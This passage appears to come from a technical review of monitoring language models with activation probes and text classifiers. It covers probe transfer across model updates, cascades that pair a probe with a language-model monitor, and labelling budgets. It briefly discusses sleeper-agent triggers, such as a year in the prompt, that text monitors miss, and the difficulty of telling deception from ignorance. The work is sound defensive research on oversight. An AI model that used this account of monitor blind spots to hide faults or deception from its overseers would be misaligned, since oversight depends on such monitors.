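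The comparison between ActMap and semantic entropy isn't entirely fair, because ActMap used thousands of labels from each model and semantic entropy used none. Unlike ActMap, semantic entropy can also be applied to a new model unchanged. A stronger language model that can answer the questions correctly might beat both, but a text classifier with no better knowledge than the monitored model has little evidence for telling right answers from wrong ones.

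Sleeper agents are another example. If the trigger is a year in the prompt, a text classifier that hasn't been told about it has no reason to flag it. Anthropic's researchers could detect it in the activations, at least for faults they had planted. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous states can be detected only in activations, and nobody has settled this for faults that arise naturally.

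Behaviour labels therefore differ in whether a judge can assign them from the text alone. The prompt and completion are enough to decide whether a completion is unsafe. Llama Guard supplied these labels for Bakker and Louizos, so a developer could run Llama Guard itself and use a probe only to save money. But the text may not be enough to decide whether an answer reflects ignorance or deception. A transferred probe would be most valuable for that decision, but transfer has worked least reliably there, as the hallucination and maths results showed.

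### Combining a probe with a language-model monitor

An operator doesn't have to choose between a cheap probe and an expensive text monitor. McKenzie and colleagues combined them as follows:

1. The probe scores every conversation.
2. The system ranks the conversations by score and selects a fixed share from the middle of the ranking, where the probe is least certain.
3. A language model rates the selected conversations.
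4. For these, the final score is the average of the two scores. The others keep the probe's score.

Using the language model on only some conversations and relying on the probe for the rest usually took a half to a third of the computation needed to reach the same accuracy with the language model alone. For example, using a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 40% of the conversations and the probe on the rest was as accurate as using the Llama model on all of them. Even a fine-tuned model with one billion parameters, which was less accurate than the probe, improved the combined result, so the two must have been making different mistakes. Adding the probe did not improve the accuracy of the best monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, but the combination came close to that accuracy with much less computation.

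Operators would need to adapt the second step before using it. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the two classes met in the middle of the ranking. If only one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes, the middle consists of ordinary conversations, and nearly all the high-stakes ones are near the top. The language model would then review harmless conversations. The cascades at Google and Anthropic avoid this by using score thresholds instead.

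A combined system also makes it easier to change models. The operator can start by sending all traffic to the text monitor and using its judgements as provisional labels for a new probe. As tests show that the new or transferred probe works, the operator can send less traffic to the expensive text monitor.

### A fine-tune of a monitored model

Suppose a company has probes for six kinds of harm and fine-tunes the model on its own customer conversations. It should start with the old probes. If it has labelled text, it can retest them, reset their thresholds and refit any that have become worse, all without new annotation. It then has little reason to learn a map between the two models' activations.

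With behaviour labels, testing six probes takes 6 × 3,100 = 18,600 new judgements. The old probes have a fair chance of passing if the update was broad, like the instruction tuning and distillation that Tsatsos studied. Duan's results suggest more caution after a narrow update. Because the company still has the old model, it can first realign the activations without labels, then use its judgements to test the repaired probes. Fitting six new probes as well would take another 60,000 labels.

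### A larger model in a known family

Suppose the company moves from an 8-billion-parameter model to a 32-billion-parameter one from the same family. The old probes usually won't run on the larger model's wider activations. For text labels, the obvious choice is to fit new probes on the old texts. The label law predicts that the larger model will need fewer labels than the smaller one did, so the existing dataset should be big enough. If running the whole dataset through the new model takes too long, anchors could provide a temporary probe within hours.

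For unsafe completions, the company could transfer the probes with anchors or a map and use a guard model to check what they flag. A probe has been moved successfully from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to a 70-billion-parameter one, which is encouraging, but that probe predicted correct answers to exam questions, not safety.

For the model's own mistakes, it would be wiser to plan for new labels from the start, because a larger model gets different questions wrong and the maps tested so far have moved hallucination probes poorly. Dardini and Calegari trained a new detector on Qwen3-32B and got an average AUROC of 0.868 on three datasets, where the detector from Qwen3-8B had been close to guessing. They didn't try a map or anchors, so the result shows only that training on the larger model beat reusing the old detector unchanged.

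### A new architecture from another developer

The hardest case is a model from another company with an unfamiliar design. If that company offers it only through an API, a text classifier is the only one of the five options that can be used. Even if the weights are public, a text classifier should be the first monitor.

With text labels, the company should then run its 78,600 labelled texts through the new model and train ordinary probes. With behaviour labels, it can try both a map and anchors, using a small set of labelled examples to choose between them and a separate set for the final test. Not counting that small set, testing all six probes takes 18,600 labels. If four pass and two fail, replacing the two brings the total to 38,600, compared with 78,600 for six new probes. If all six fail, the total is also 78,600. Safety probes did so badly on Gemma and GPT-OSS that the company should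 budget for that outcome.

Restrictions on sharing data can change the decision. A team might have a probe for weapons-related requests but no permission to give the training prompts to whoever runs the new model. Bakker and Louizos suggest transfer for such situations, but in their safety experiments the anchors were the training prompts themselves, so the new model's operator would need those texts, though not their labels. Using anchors from public benchmarks, as Kim and Han did, would avoid sharing the prompts. So would using a map fitted on public text, as long as someone can still run the old model or has kept its activations. However, the public texts may not cover weapons at all, and the team still needs somebody with permission to run the final test.
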